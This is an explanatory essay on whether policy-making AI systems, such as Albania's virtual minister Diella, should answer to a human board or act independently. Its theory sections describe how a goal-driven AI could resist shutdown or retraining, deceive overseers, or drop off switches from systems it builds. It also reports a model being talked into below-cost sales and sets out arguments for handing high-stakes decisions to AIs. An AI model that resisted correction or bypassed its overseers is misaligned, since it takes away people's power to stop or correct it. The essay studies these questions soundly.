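# Whether an AI that advises on or sets policy should answer to a human board or run independently

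## What advisory and governing AIs are, and where they exist

In September 2025, Albania's government named Diella, an AI system, minister of state for artificial intelligence, with public procurement as its announced task. No AI system had held a cabinet title before. Governments and state companies use a small number of other AI systems in making policy, most with more modest titles. Some draft text for officials, some recommend decisions, and at least one has a vote. A few writers want more capable systems to decide policy themselves. In either role, someone has to settle whether the system answers to a group of people who can inspect and overrule it or does its routine work independently, as a judge does.

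### Albania's virtual minister

Diella started on 19 January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. According to the Council of Ministers, as reported in JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, it had logged 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal. The portal's existing software produced those documents, and Diella directed people to them.

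Prime Minister Edi Rama made much larger claims for Diella when it was promoted. In a Facebook post, he called it a "member of the Cabinet who is not present physically", the Associated Press reported in the Denver Gazette's *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*. He said public tenders would become "100% incorruptible", according to Deutsche Welle in Vox News' *DW* (2025). Diella was to take over procurement duties in stages. On 18 September, Rama played parliament a recorded speech by the avatar, a woman in traditional dress. He used his own speaking time because the presidential decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities, as he explained in Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*. The opposition protested, and the session closed after 25 minutes with 82 Socialist votes for the new government.

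A year later, nobody had shown that Diella had decided a single tender. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (EFE, in El País, 2026) described a minister with no building, staff or budget. Reporters from the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network had just concluded that Diella's role in public tenders remained unclear. Reida Kashta, who heads the Public Procurement Agency, told them that the project was still in development and that its managers had only just finished writing the technical specifications.

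Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes. In Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he said losing bidders would be able to check every page of a procedure by hand. That would be an audit, which here means the power to inspect a system, its records and its results, but not to change its decisions.

Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs Diella using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The agency is under the prime minister's authority, according to Tirana Times, and buys a lot of software and equipment. On 16 December 2025, Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, had taken action against eight people over the agency's tenders. AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were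 placed under house arrest. SPAK alleges that the group used threats and violence to make competing firms withdraw their appeals, so that companies chosen in advance would win.

Karçanaj resigned in February 2026, some weeks after a court suspended her, and Igli Tafa, the head of the national cybersecurity agency, replaced her, according to NOA's *Dorëheqje e vonuar, ikën Mirlinda Karçanaj, Rama vendos kreun e ri* (2026). Delibashi left house arrest on 24 March. Both women face charges of violating equal treatment in tenders as members of a structured criminal group, according to Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI, Mirlinda Karcanaj del*. Karçanaj later had to report regularly to prosecutors, who have seized assets worth 40 million euros from her and four other suspects.

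These are accusations, and EFE found no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing, but the case is still relevant to its design. One allegation reported in Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* is that the two directors favoured certain companies through unlawfully set criteria. Software that scores bids accurately against rigged criteria will still pick the company those criteria favour. Removing officials from the scoring leaves the outcome open to influence from the official who writes the criteria and the agency that maintains the software.

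### The Constitutional Court's decision

Two presidential decrees of September 2025, one appointing the prime minister and one appointing his cabinet, make Prime Minister Rama legally responsible for setting up and operating Diella, the virtual minister. Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those passages, arguing that the president had invented a ministerial structure, given the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor statute, and ignored the rules on who may become a minister. The court dismissed the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

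The court considered three routes by which it could hear the case and found that none applied (Radio Nacional, 2026, gives the fullest account). The first is the abstract review of normative acts, or general rules. The court held that the contested passages are not normative, because they address one person, the appointed prime minister, and do not by themselves create powers or structures. The second is a dispute over powers between constitutional bodies. One fifth of the deputies can bring a case, but these deputies had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed. The third is a check on whether an office-holder meets the conditions for office. The court found that there was no office-holder to check, because nothing in the decrees appoints Diella to the Council of Ministers.

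The judges described the virtual minister as an inanimate program that represents no natural person, has no legal capacity and cannot act independently, according to passages from the ruling in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The rules on eligibility and incompatible offices therefore do not apply to it. It is also not a ministry, because a ministry is a legal person with its own organisation, assets and responsibility. It is an instrument for processing procurement data faster, with the aim of preventing unlawful acts.

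The deputies complained that Diella lacked the qualifications of a minister, and the court replied that, for this reason, there was no minister whose appointment it could review. A government can apparently give software a minister's title and avoid this kind of review as long as the title carries no legal power. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* pointed out in October that the court had only declined to examine the appointment and had not confirmed it as constitutional.

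The judges then set out conditions for any public body that uses AI. The use must have a clear and foreseeable basis in law, especially where the output can affect people's rights or obligations. The institution must guarantee human and institutional oversight, cybersecurity, data protection and safeguards against discrimination and algorithmic bias. It must be possible to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data. 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) quotes the judges' statement that a technological tool "cannot create, expand, transfer or replace" a public power. Responsibility for whatever an authority does through AI stays with the body or official to whom the law gave the power.

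The court did not need any of this to dismiss the request, so it probably carries less weight than the dismissal. One judge in the majority raised roughly this objection in a separate opinion. The judge wrote that finding the passages not normative was enough, and that the court had gone on to examine questions the deputies never raised.

The last condition also shifts some responsibility away from Rama. He is responsible for setting up Diella and for how it functions. If Diella one day ranks the bids for a road contract, the body with the legal power to award that contract is responsible for the award, regardless of the ranking.

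Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They would have examined the merits and struck the passages down, reasoning that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. In their view, presenting Diella as a minister conflicts with the law on how the state administration and the Council of Ministers work, so it was more than a political choice or a matter of image. The majority looked at the legal effect of the decrees, while the dissenters also considered what the government was telling the public.

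### The basic terms

An *advisory AI* is a system that recommends policy while a person or body keeps the legal power to decide. Under the court's interpretation, Diella can be at most an advisory AI. An *AI governing body* is an AI system, or an institution run by one, whose decisions take effect without a human approving each one. In September 2025, Rama suggested something closer to a governing body when he promised that tenders would be free of corruption because people would no longer handle them.

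A *board* is a group of people with defined powers over an AI that advises or governs, such as audit, veto or dismissal. It may hold all of these powers itself or share them with courts, auditors and parliaments. One such power is the *override*, the power to block, reverse or replace a particular decision. Diella has no board. It answers to an agency under the prime minister and to the prime minister himself, so the same politician sponsors and oversees the system. Parliament can question him, but it has no powers over the system.

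A *mandate* is the written goal, scope and limits given to a body that decides on others' behalf. Diella's mandate has little detail: the government describes it as making public services more accessible, digitising all state documents and processes, and bringing AI into the country's most important sectors, and does not mention tenders in that passage. An overseer would have no standard for judging whether the system had exceeded its mandate.

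*Accountability* means having to disclose what one did, justify it to someone, and face consequences. Software can partly do the first two. It can keep complete logs, and a language model will produce reasons on request, though those reasons may not describe how it arrived at the output. But Diella has no career, money or liberty to lose, so a person has to face the consequences instead, as the court insisted. Whether that is fair to the person depends on how much of the decision was theirs.

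Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it is disposed to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by those entitled to order it. This hardly matters for a procurement chatbot, because an engineer can switch it off. The legal power to suspend a much more capable system would be effective only to the extent that the system was disposed to allow it or engineers could force it.

### Formal and real authority

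The Albanian court settled who has the legal right to decide, but it could not settle who will in fact decide. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*, which in their model goes to whoever has the information.

The model has a principal, who holds the formal authority, and an agent, who makes proposals. One project is best for the principal and one is best for the agent, and some of the others are so bad that nobody would choose blindly. By spending effort, the principal learns what each project would bring with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. A principal who is informed picks her own best project, worth *B* to her. A principal who is not informed does best to approve what an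 informed agent recommends, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the agent's favourite project also suits the principal. With *g(E)* as the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

*EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)*.

The agent has real authority whenever he is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability *(1 − E)e*. In those cases she keeps her full right to overrule him but has no reason to use it.

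The principal puts in effort up to the point where its marginal cost equals *(1 − αe)B*, which shrinks as the agent becomes better informed and as his interests come closer to hers. If, for illustration, *g(E)* = *BE²*/2, her best choice is *E* = 1 − *αe*. With a mediocre adviser (*e* = 0.4, *α* = 0.5), she informs herself 80% of the time, and the adviser's choice prevails in 8% of cases. With a good adviser (*e* = 0.9, *α* = 0.9) under the same rules, she informs herself 19% of the time, and the adviser's choice prevails in about 73% of cases.

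If the agent is an AI, *α* roughly represents *alignment*, the match between what the AI pursues and what the people it serves want or would endorse. *E* may be low because the overseer chooses to make little effort, or because there is a *capability gap*, a difference between what the AI can work out and what its overseers can check. In the second case, more effort helps her little. The principal in the model knows *α*, but an overseer who overestimates it will check too seldom and approve too much. She therefore needs *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability.

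One half of the original argument applies less well to AI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent works harder when the principal interferes less, which is their main reason for giving the agent formal authority. It is not obvious that software analyses a tender less thoroughly when an official will read the result. Anyone who wants to give an AI the formal right to decide will need another reason, such as speed or protection from political pressure.

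### From drafting to deciding alone

An AI's role in policy can be ranked by what must still happen before its output binds anyone. At the lowest level, the AI drafts or summarises, and an official rewrites the text and signs it. At the second level it recommends one of several options, at the third it decides subject to veto, and at the highest it decides alone. The largest step is from recommending to deciding subject to veto. A recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it, but a decision subject to veto takes effect unless someone blocks it, even if the board was too busy to review it.

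Most current government uses of AI are at the low end. The British government announced a set of tools called Humphrey in January 2025. One of them, Redbox, summarises documents and helps officials draft briefings, another sorts responses to public consultations, and a third searches decades of parliamentary debate. Ireland's May 2025 guidelines for the public service call for human oversight, and departments' own rules also cover drafting with AI. Ukraine's tool for analysing government decrees is also at the low end, as long as an official reads its output before someone else signs.

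Even an AI low on the range can have a small amount of real authority. Whoever writes the first draft of a policy paper chooses the options in it, and a minister with twenty minutes to read the file will rarely add another.

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026, and of the boards of federal bodies and state companies. It was to analyse decisions as ministers discussed them and give technical advice. Ministers would still make the decisions, so this is an advisory AI in the strict sense, though at an unusually high level of government.

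Kazakhstan's case falls between advising and deciding. Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds the state's stakes in oil, uranium, railways and other industries, announced in October 2025 that an AI system called SKAI would sit on its board of directors with a vote. This board governs the fund and is not a board set up to oversee an AI. The vote gives SKAI more power than an adviser has, because it counts without anyone's approval. But the human directors can outvote SKAI, so its vote would settle a matter only when they were evenly split. Its authority would depend more on how often that happens, and how often directors follow its lead before the vote, than on its title.

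This section describes the roles of these systems as their governments and owners announced them. An announcement is not evidence of use. In its first year, Diella had a title from the top of the range but, according to the procurement agency, no working function in tenders at any level.

Automated systems do decide alone in some routine administration. Since 2017, German law has allowed authorities to issue fully automated decisions if a statute permits it and the case leaves no room for discretion. Policymaking consists largely of discretion, and none of the systems above has a general power to exercise it. In a 2019 survey, a quarter of Europeans favoured some government by algorithm, and AI candidates have run for office in several countries without winning. One of these campaigns showed that a company supplying the AI can withdraw it, a power that no constitution mentions. In 2024 Victor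 Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to do the job with the help of VIC, a chatbot he had built on ChatGPT. OpenAI said this broke its rules and cut off his access. Diella also depends on OpenAI's models, through Microsoft's cloud, so these two foreign companies could in practice suspend it, as could Albania's prime minister and AKSHI.

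## The case for an AI that answers to a human board

OpenAI could end Victor Miller's use of its chatbot because the chatbot could not prevent it. Supporters of a human board want people to be able to stop far more capable AI systems too. Their main reason is that nobody can yet verify that such a system is aligned, so people must remain able to correct its mistakes. They also argue that the public can question and punish a board in ways that do not work on software, and that officials who stop making decisions forget how to make them.

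### Mistakes that nobody foresaw

A parliament that hands a policy field to an AI must write down what it wants, and developers must then train a system to pursue it. Either step can fail. Suppose the mandate is to reduce unemployment, and the developers reward the system whenever the number of registered jobseekers falls. The system could earn that reward by making registration tiresome, without reducing unemployment. Even with a better measure, it might learn a different goal that earned the same rewards in training, and no test can currently establish which goal it has learned.

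Ten years of good policy decisions would not prove that an AI has the right goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that a capable system with the wrong goal could pursue the intended one for as long as its programmers were able to correct it, and stop once they no longer were.

The case for a board therefore holds even if misalignment is unlikely, because people cannot rule it out and some mistakes are permanent. A parliament can repeal a bad tax, but some policies have effects that no later decision can undo. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an AI stops climate change but permanently turns the sky orange as a side effect.

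Corrigibility also has a political advantage. Nayebi (2026) describes it as a more "universally neutral" safety target than a specification of everything people value. Parties that disagree about what an AI should pursue in pensions policy might still agree that somebody must be able to stop it.

### Why an AI with a fixed goal has reason to resist

Soares and colleagues define a corrigible system as one that tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive the people making the attempt. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds. Under this definition, an AI that obeyed every veto would still not be corrigible if it chose its reports so that the board rarely wanted to veto anything.

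Theory predicts the opposite behaviour by default. Suppose an agent always picks the action with the highest expected score on a fixed utility function *U*, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and its overseers plan to replace *U* with a better function, *U\**. The agent evaluates this plan by *U*, and a future in which it pursues *U\** will almost always score worse. This holds even if the agent knows that its programmers meant *U\** all along, and even if it has no fear of death or desire for power. In the unemployment example, a board that corrected the measure would make the official count rise, so an AI that scores outcomes by that count would rate the correction as a loss.

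Soares and colleagues want a system that has no incentive to deceive its overseers or tamper with the switch. They reject the remedy of subtracting points for such behavior, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The agent would still gain if its overseers believed something false, so it would have reason to look for kinds of influence that the penalty's definition failed to cover.

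The formal part of their paper uses a very small model to show how hard that is. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if they press the button and otherwise do its normal work. It should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and any new agents it builds should obey the button too.

It is hard to set how many points an agent should get for shutting down. If it gets too few, it gains by keeping the programmers away from the shutdown button, while too many give it a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. Even if the points for shutting down equal what the agent expects to earn by continuing, they stop being equal as soon as its prospects change.

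Soares and colleagues therefore examine a variation on a technique by Stuart Armstrong, called utility indifference. Let *N* be the agent's score for normal work and *S* its score for shutting down. For each first action *a*, they add to *S* a correction

*f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]*,

so that the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. It now shuts down on command and will not pay anything to influence the programmers' choice. But it will not pay anything to preserve its own obedience either. If it writes the software for the heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines halt on command would cost a minute's work, it leaves that feature out.

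The agent also plans as if the button will never be pressed. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent just watches the toss, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, it expects 10, because it counts only the cases without a press, and the coin lands heads in all of those. A finance AI with this flaw might take a wild gamble with public money and arrange for its board to suspend it if the gamble failed.

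The paper leaves the problem open, and later work has mostly confirmed that it is difficult. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the shutdown button, even to their own disadvantage. There has been some progress. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Nayebi has designed a framework that provably meets the criteria for corrigibility. It ranks goals in strict order, so that no amount of success on a lower goal can outweigh a higher one. But the proof applies to an agent with a known design, so developers would still face the problem of verifying that a system they had trained was such an agent.

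These results concern agents that maximise an expected score. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to maximising such a score. The results are therefore better evidence about what could go wrong with a very capable, goal-directed system than about how the tools governments use today behave.

### The off-switch game

The mistake may be giving the AI a fixed goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an AI that aims to give a person what she wants but is unsure what that is. The model is a game between a human and a robot, which here can stand for a board and an AI governing body.

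The AI is considering one action, which would be worth *U* to the human. She can tell whether *U* is good or bad for her, but the AI has only a range of possible values with probabilities attached. It moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human. The payoff is *U*.
- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of *U*, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

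Both players receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. The only open question is who should make the final decision.

Suppose the human never errs and allows the action exactly when *U* is zero or more. Waiting then replaces every bad outcome with a zero and keeps all the good ones. Compared with the best the AI could do alone, its gain from waiting is

*Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)*.

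If the human allows good actions and stops harmful ones, the AI's expected gain from letting the human decide is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out well or badly. An AI in this position has no reason to disable its off switch.

Neth retells Russell's numerical example of this. An AI assistant could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as it knows, the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to +60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, which makes the booking worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

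The gain of 8 arises because the assistant can learn about the hotel from Alice's refusal. If lightning cut the assistant's power, it would learn nothing about the hotel and would have reason to guard against the interruption. An agent with a fixed goal treats intervention by its overseers the same way, as an interruption to guard against and not as evidence about what to do.

### What a fallible board is worth

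Real boards make mistakes. Suppose an AI proposes new port fees that are worth +10 to the country with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting unchecked yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A board with perfect judgement approves the good version and blocks the bad one, which yields 8. If the board misjudges either kind with probability *e*, it approves the good version with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so the result is

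*0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e*.

The board helps only if this is more than 4, which means that *e* has to be below one third.

| Board's error rate | Average value with the board | Gain over acting unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | +4 |
| 10% | 6.8 | +2.8 |
| 20% | 5.6 | +1.6 |
| 33⅓% | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 2 | −2 |

Two thirds of a bad board's losses come from refusing good proposals, because there are more good proposals than bad ones. A board that approves everything yields 4, the same as having no board, though the public may believe that somebody checked the proposals.

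The one-third limit on the board's error rate falls as the AI's proposals improve. Let *G* be the expected gain from good proposals, here 8, and *L* the expected loss from bad ones, here 4. If the AI would otherwise act on its proposals, the board helps when its error rate *e* is below *L/(G + L)*. Suppose the AI improves until only 5% of its proposals are bad. Then *G* is 9.5 and *L* is 1, so the board helps only if its error rate is below about 10%.

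A larger possible loss, by contrast, strengthens the case for a board. If the rare bad proposal would cause a loss of 200 instead of 20, acting unchecked is worth −0.5, while a board that errs 40% of the time still yields 1.7. So even a mediocre board is worth having for proposals that could end in disaster, though it may be a nuisance for routine ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model of human error, in which the human is most likely to be wrong when little is at stake. She approves an action worth *U* with probability *1/(1 + exp(−U/β))*, where a higher *β* means more random judgement. In the port fees example, if *β* is 10, she approves the good version 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting for her decision is worth about 5.4. If *β* is 20, she approves the good version 62% of the time and the bad one 27% of the time. Waiting is worth 3.9, and the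 AI does slightly better by going ahead alone.

They also derive a general formula for an AI whose belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*:

*Δ = σ² × R − |μ| × C*.

*R*, a rough measure of the human's rationality, is the average increase in her probability of approving an action as the action gets better. *C* is the probability that she overrides what the AI would have done alone. The AI gains more from waiting when it is less certain and when her approval follows the action's real value more closely. It gains less when it expects a lot from its own choice and she often overrides that choice. The paper's example of a case where waiting makes no sense is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

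Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI produces less value when it is less certain than its evidence warrants, and that the loss gets steeper as the number of available actions grows. Designers therefore have a reason not to make the AI as unsure as possible, especially in policy, where the number of options is very large.

### An AI that is sure of itself

An AI's reason to defer to humans depends on its uncertainty about what they want, so that reason weakens as the AI learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI certain of what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs.

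Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. It describes an AI that is unsure which of three utility functions is right. While pursuing the first, the AI notices its programmers approaching the shutdown button and infers that the first must be wrong. This gives it a reason to shut down, because the humans apparently know which of the other two is right. But it could also avoid shutdown, learn the right function by observing people, and then pursue that function more effectively than they could. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it has reason to resist shutdown now. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as a reply to Russell's research centre at Berkeley from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and colleagues wrote their paper.

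What the AI is unsure about matters a great deal. Soares and colleagues had already described an AI told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows with formal examples that if programmers make errors in the set of goals the AI considers possible, the AI can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command.

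Neth shows that a confident AI will stop asking if it has even slight doubts about the human's answers. In this version of the example, the hotel is worth anything from −10 to +90 to Alice, so booking outright is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If the assistant believes that Alice's answer misrepresents what she really wants more than about 1.2% of the time, it does better to book without asking. The board in the port-fees example could err in up to a third of cases. Alice can err far less often because the assistant expects to lose so little by ignoring her.

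But the AI may be overconfident. Suppose it believes that its port fees have an 80% chance of being good, the true figure is 50%, and the board errs 40% of the time. By the AI's estimate, waiting is worth 3.2 and acting is worth 4, so it acts. At the true odds, acting is worth −5 and waiting −1. This is Neth's main criticism. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying an AI's goal exactly, but if people's answers can mislead, designers have to get the AI's starting beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

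Even a well-informed AI with the right goal may have reason to bypass a rational person. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that helps someone delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which one the deletion code was written for. Code for the new system crashes an old computer, while code for the old system merely fails on a new one. The best plan is for the AI to run code for the old system without asking and to ask only about code for the new one. This gives an average payoff of 1.75, compared with 1 if the AI always asks.

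They also prove that an AI which already knows everything its overseer knows never needs to defer. But if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, the human can safely make the final decision. The case for letting a board decide is therefore strongest when its members know something the AI does not, or when the AI can brief them fully. A partial briefing may not help, because limited communication sometimes makes the AI defer less.

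Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that an AI that had really learned what people want would not need a human veto, and Arbital agrees. If designers knew how to choose starting beliefs that reliably led to the right values, they could build that AI and let it run. The disagreement is about whether anyone knows how to do this. According to Arbital, as of 2017, critics had immediately shot down every formal proposal. Uncertainty may still make an AI behave well if its designers set it up properly, but it does not protect people if the designers set it up wrongly, and a board is meant to provide that protection.

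An AI advising a government would also probably never finish learning what people want. Their priorities change, and a government learns much of what voters will accept only by proposing it. An AI that judged its own evidence sensibly would therefore still have some reason to ask people. This seems right for contested political choices, but less so for technical ones such as timing traffic lights.

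Another reply is that if a confident AI would not willingly submit to a board, this is, if anything, a reason to give the board powers that do not depend on the AI's consent. These could include control over the AI's computers, its access to payment systems and the legal force of its decisions. This works as long as people can enforce those powers. Soares and colleagues expect that sufficiently capable systems may be very difficult to correct without their cooperation, and they consider a failure to produce corrigible agents sufficient reason to give up on a project. On that view, a government should work out how to take authority back from an AI before handing it over.

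### People who can answer for a decision

Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, uses terms from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron to separate two kinds of accountability that people often confuse. *Forensic accountability* means determining who should answer for a particular past harm. *Agent accountability* is what someone owes to those who delegated a task to them. A board can provide both, because Parliament can dismiss board members for neglecting their duties and a court can question them about a single decision.

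Not everyone agrees that an AI cannot be punished. According to Lechterman, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders think that although an AI cannot be responsible for wrongdoing, since it lacks the relevant intentions, it can be accountable because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it.

Modifying an AI may well prevent a repeat of the error, but it is closer to repair than to punishment. The threat of punishment also helps prevent errors, since officials take more care when they have something to lose. The threat of deletion could deter an AI only if the AI acted to avoid deletion, and such an AI would also have reason to deceive its overseers or disable its off switch. A corrigible AI would accept deletion without resistance, so the threat would not deter it, and the public would have a greater need for someone else to punish.

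Without a board, it can be difficult to find the person responsible. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this the problem of many hands. The paper begins with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. The sums were trivial, but if a system that set farm subsidies were as easy to persuade, the blame might belong to the company that trained the model, the contractor that adapted it, the ministry that used it or the farmers who exploited it, and each could blame the others. A board with a legal duty to supervise the system gives a farmer harmed by its decisions one group of people to summon. Albania's Constitutional Court similarly left responsibility with whichever body holds the legal power.

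Much depends on who can hold the board to account. Lechterman cites a finding by Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane that the World Bank answers closely to the governments that authorise it but very little to the people its decisions affect. A board that a prime minister appoints and dismisses could easily have the same problem.

Punishment can also make a board worse at its job. If members lose their posts for approving disastrous policies but never for blocking good ones, they have an incentive to block too many. If they block every bad version of the port fees and half of the good ones, the result is 4, the same as with no board. Punishing unjustified refusals too would correct this in principle, but it is hard to do because nobody observes what a rejected policy would have achieved.

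### Keeping the ability to take over

In the off-switch game, switching the AI off is worth zero, which means people can go back to managing as they did before at no loss. After twenty years of AI-made policy, that may no longer be true. The officials who knew how to set port fees will have retired, and their successors will have learned to operate the system.

To include this cost in the example, suppose each refusal leaves a gap that officials fill badly, so that it is worth −5 instead of 0. The board's value falls from 8 − 12*e* to 7 − 15*e*, and it now helps only if it errs less than 20% of the time. If a refusal is worth −10, the limit is about 11%. At −20, refusing is as bad as the worst outcome of the proposal, and even a board with perfect judgement adds nothing. The error rate *e* is also likely to rise, since people who no longer make policy will probably find it harder to recognise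 bad policy. The AI would then decide policy in practice, even though the board kept its formal authority.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) traces the idea to a story by E. M. Forster, in which a Machine keeps people alive and supplied until they can no longer do without it. Russell calls the condition enfeeblement. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Clark also cites, count it among the catastrophic risks from AI and describe people gradually coming to depend on systems that make the decisions. This can happen without anyone choosing it, because each ministry saves money by delegating one more task, and the loss becomes visible only when someone tries to take a task back. This objection differs from the objection that people are unfree under any ruler they cannot control, because it would apply even if they did not mind being ruled.

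This is the least well supported of the arguments for a board. It is plausible that officials would lose skills, but the size of the effect is a guess, because novels and warnings about catastrophe do not establish how quickly officials lose a skill, which skills they lose first, or how long it would take to rebuild them.

A board is also only a partial remedy. By reviewing an AI's proposals, board members get practice in judging policy but not in making it, and the thousands of officials who would have to take over after a shutdown get no practice at all. To keep their skills, officials would have to go on making some decisions themselves, including some that the AI would make better. The first board would probably consist of people who had once run ministries without AI. Unless officials kept making decisions themselves, nobody with that experience would be available to serve on the board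 a generation later.

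## The case for an AI body that runs independently

Those who want AI to have more influence over policy worry mainly about human failings, such as officials who hide bad news and ministers who plan only as far as the next election, while supporters of a human board worry mainly about the AI. Proposals for giving AI more influence vary widely. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written influential scenarios of superhuman AI, expects trustworthy AI advice to improve decisions that people still make. Ozzie Gooen, in *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, wants AI to help supervise the leaders of institutions. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions themselves. Of the three, only Bentham's Bulldog proposes an AI governing body, and the arguments for better advice or supervision do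 not automatically support one.

### Advice that is hard to ignore

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shulman described what a trusted AI adviser would have changed at each stage of the COVID-19 pandemic. Many of the decisions he discusses were bad even for the people who made them. Local officials in Wuhan may have withheld information from their superiors to protect their careers, and the outbreak then damaged the whole leadership. An AI told to serve the country's objectives would have advised them to report what they knew, and an official who followed that advice could have cited it if anyone complained. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its own test while preventing others from testing. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election, and an AI could have shown him which rules and officials were slowing it down.

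Shulman also thinks governments should have spent at least ten times as much on producing vaccines early. Politicians held back partly because a minister who buys a useless vaccine is easier to blame than one who buys a good vaccine late. If everyone could see what a reliable AI recommended, a minister who ignored it would be easier to blame. The published summary, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, compares ignoring such advice to fabricating a balance sheet.

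The AI only advises under this proposal, but a minister who cannot reject its advice without looking like a fraud has little real authority. If the advice were as good as Shulman hopes, the AI could come close to governing without any legal power to do so.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that intelligence alone may not be able to answer some social questions. Shulman replied that some people forecast political and economic events better than others, so there is evidently skill involved. Wiblin also doubted that the public would trust the AI. Shulman thinks leaders could act on advice from systems their own allies had built or audited, without first convincing everybody else. Finally, Wiblin suggested that an opposition party could ask its AI how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman answered that sabotage works only if voters blame the wrong party, and that even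 5% of voters using AI to assign blame correctly could have an enormous effect.

That last answer assumes voters will choose an honest AI. Shulman himself points out that people prefer news that flatters their side and might choose an AI that does the same. He also imagines a regime that scores officials for loyalty and uses AI to raise the scores, until its future leaders sincerely believe its propaganda. He expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better.

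### Supervising the people in charge

Gooen, whose main interest is corruption and dishonesty at the top of organisations, suggests that AI could make it feasible to demand a 99.99% rate of not taking bribes or telling lies. For a team of 20 people to meet that standard, each could have only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of a lapse, assuming that their lapses are independent. Nobody could establish that about a person, but testers could offer an AI 30,000 bribes and, if it refused them all, be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1 in 10,000 bribes of that kind. However, a real briber would look for a kind of bribe that the testers had not tried, and a bribe that worked on one copy of the system would work on every copy.

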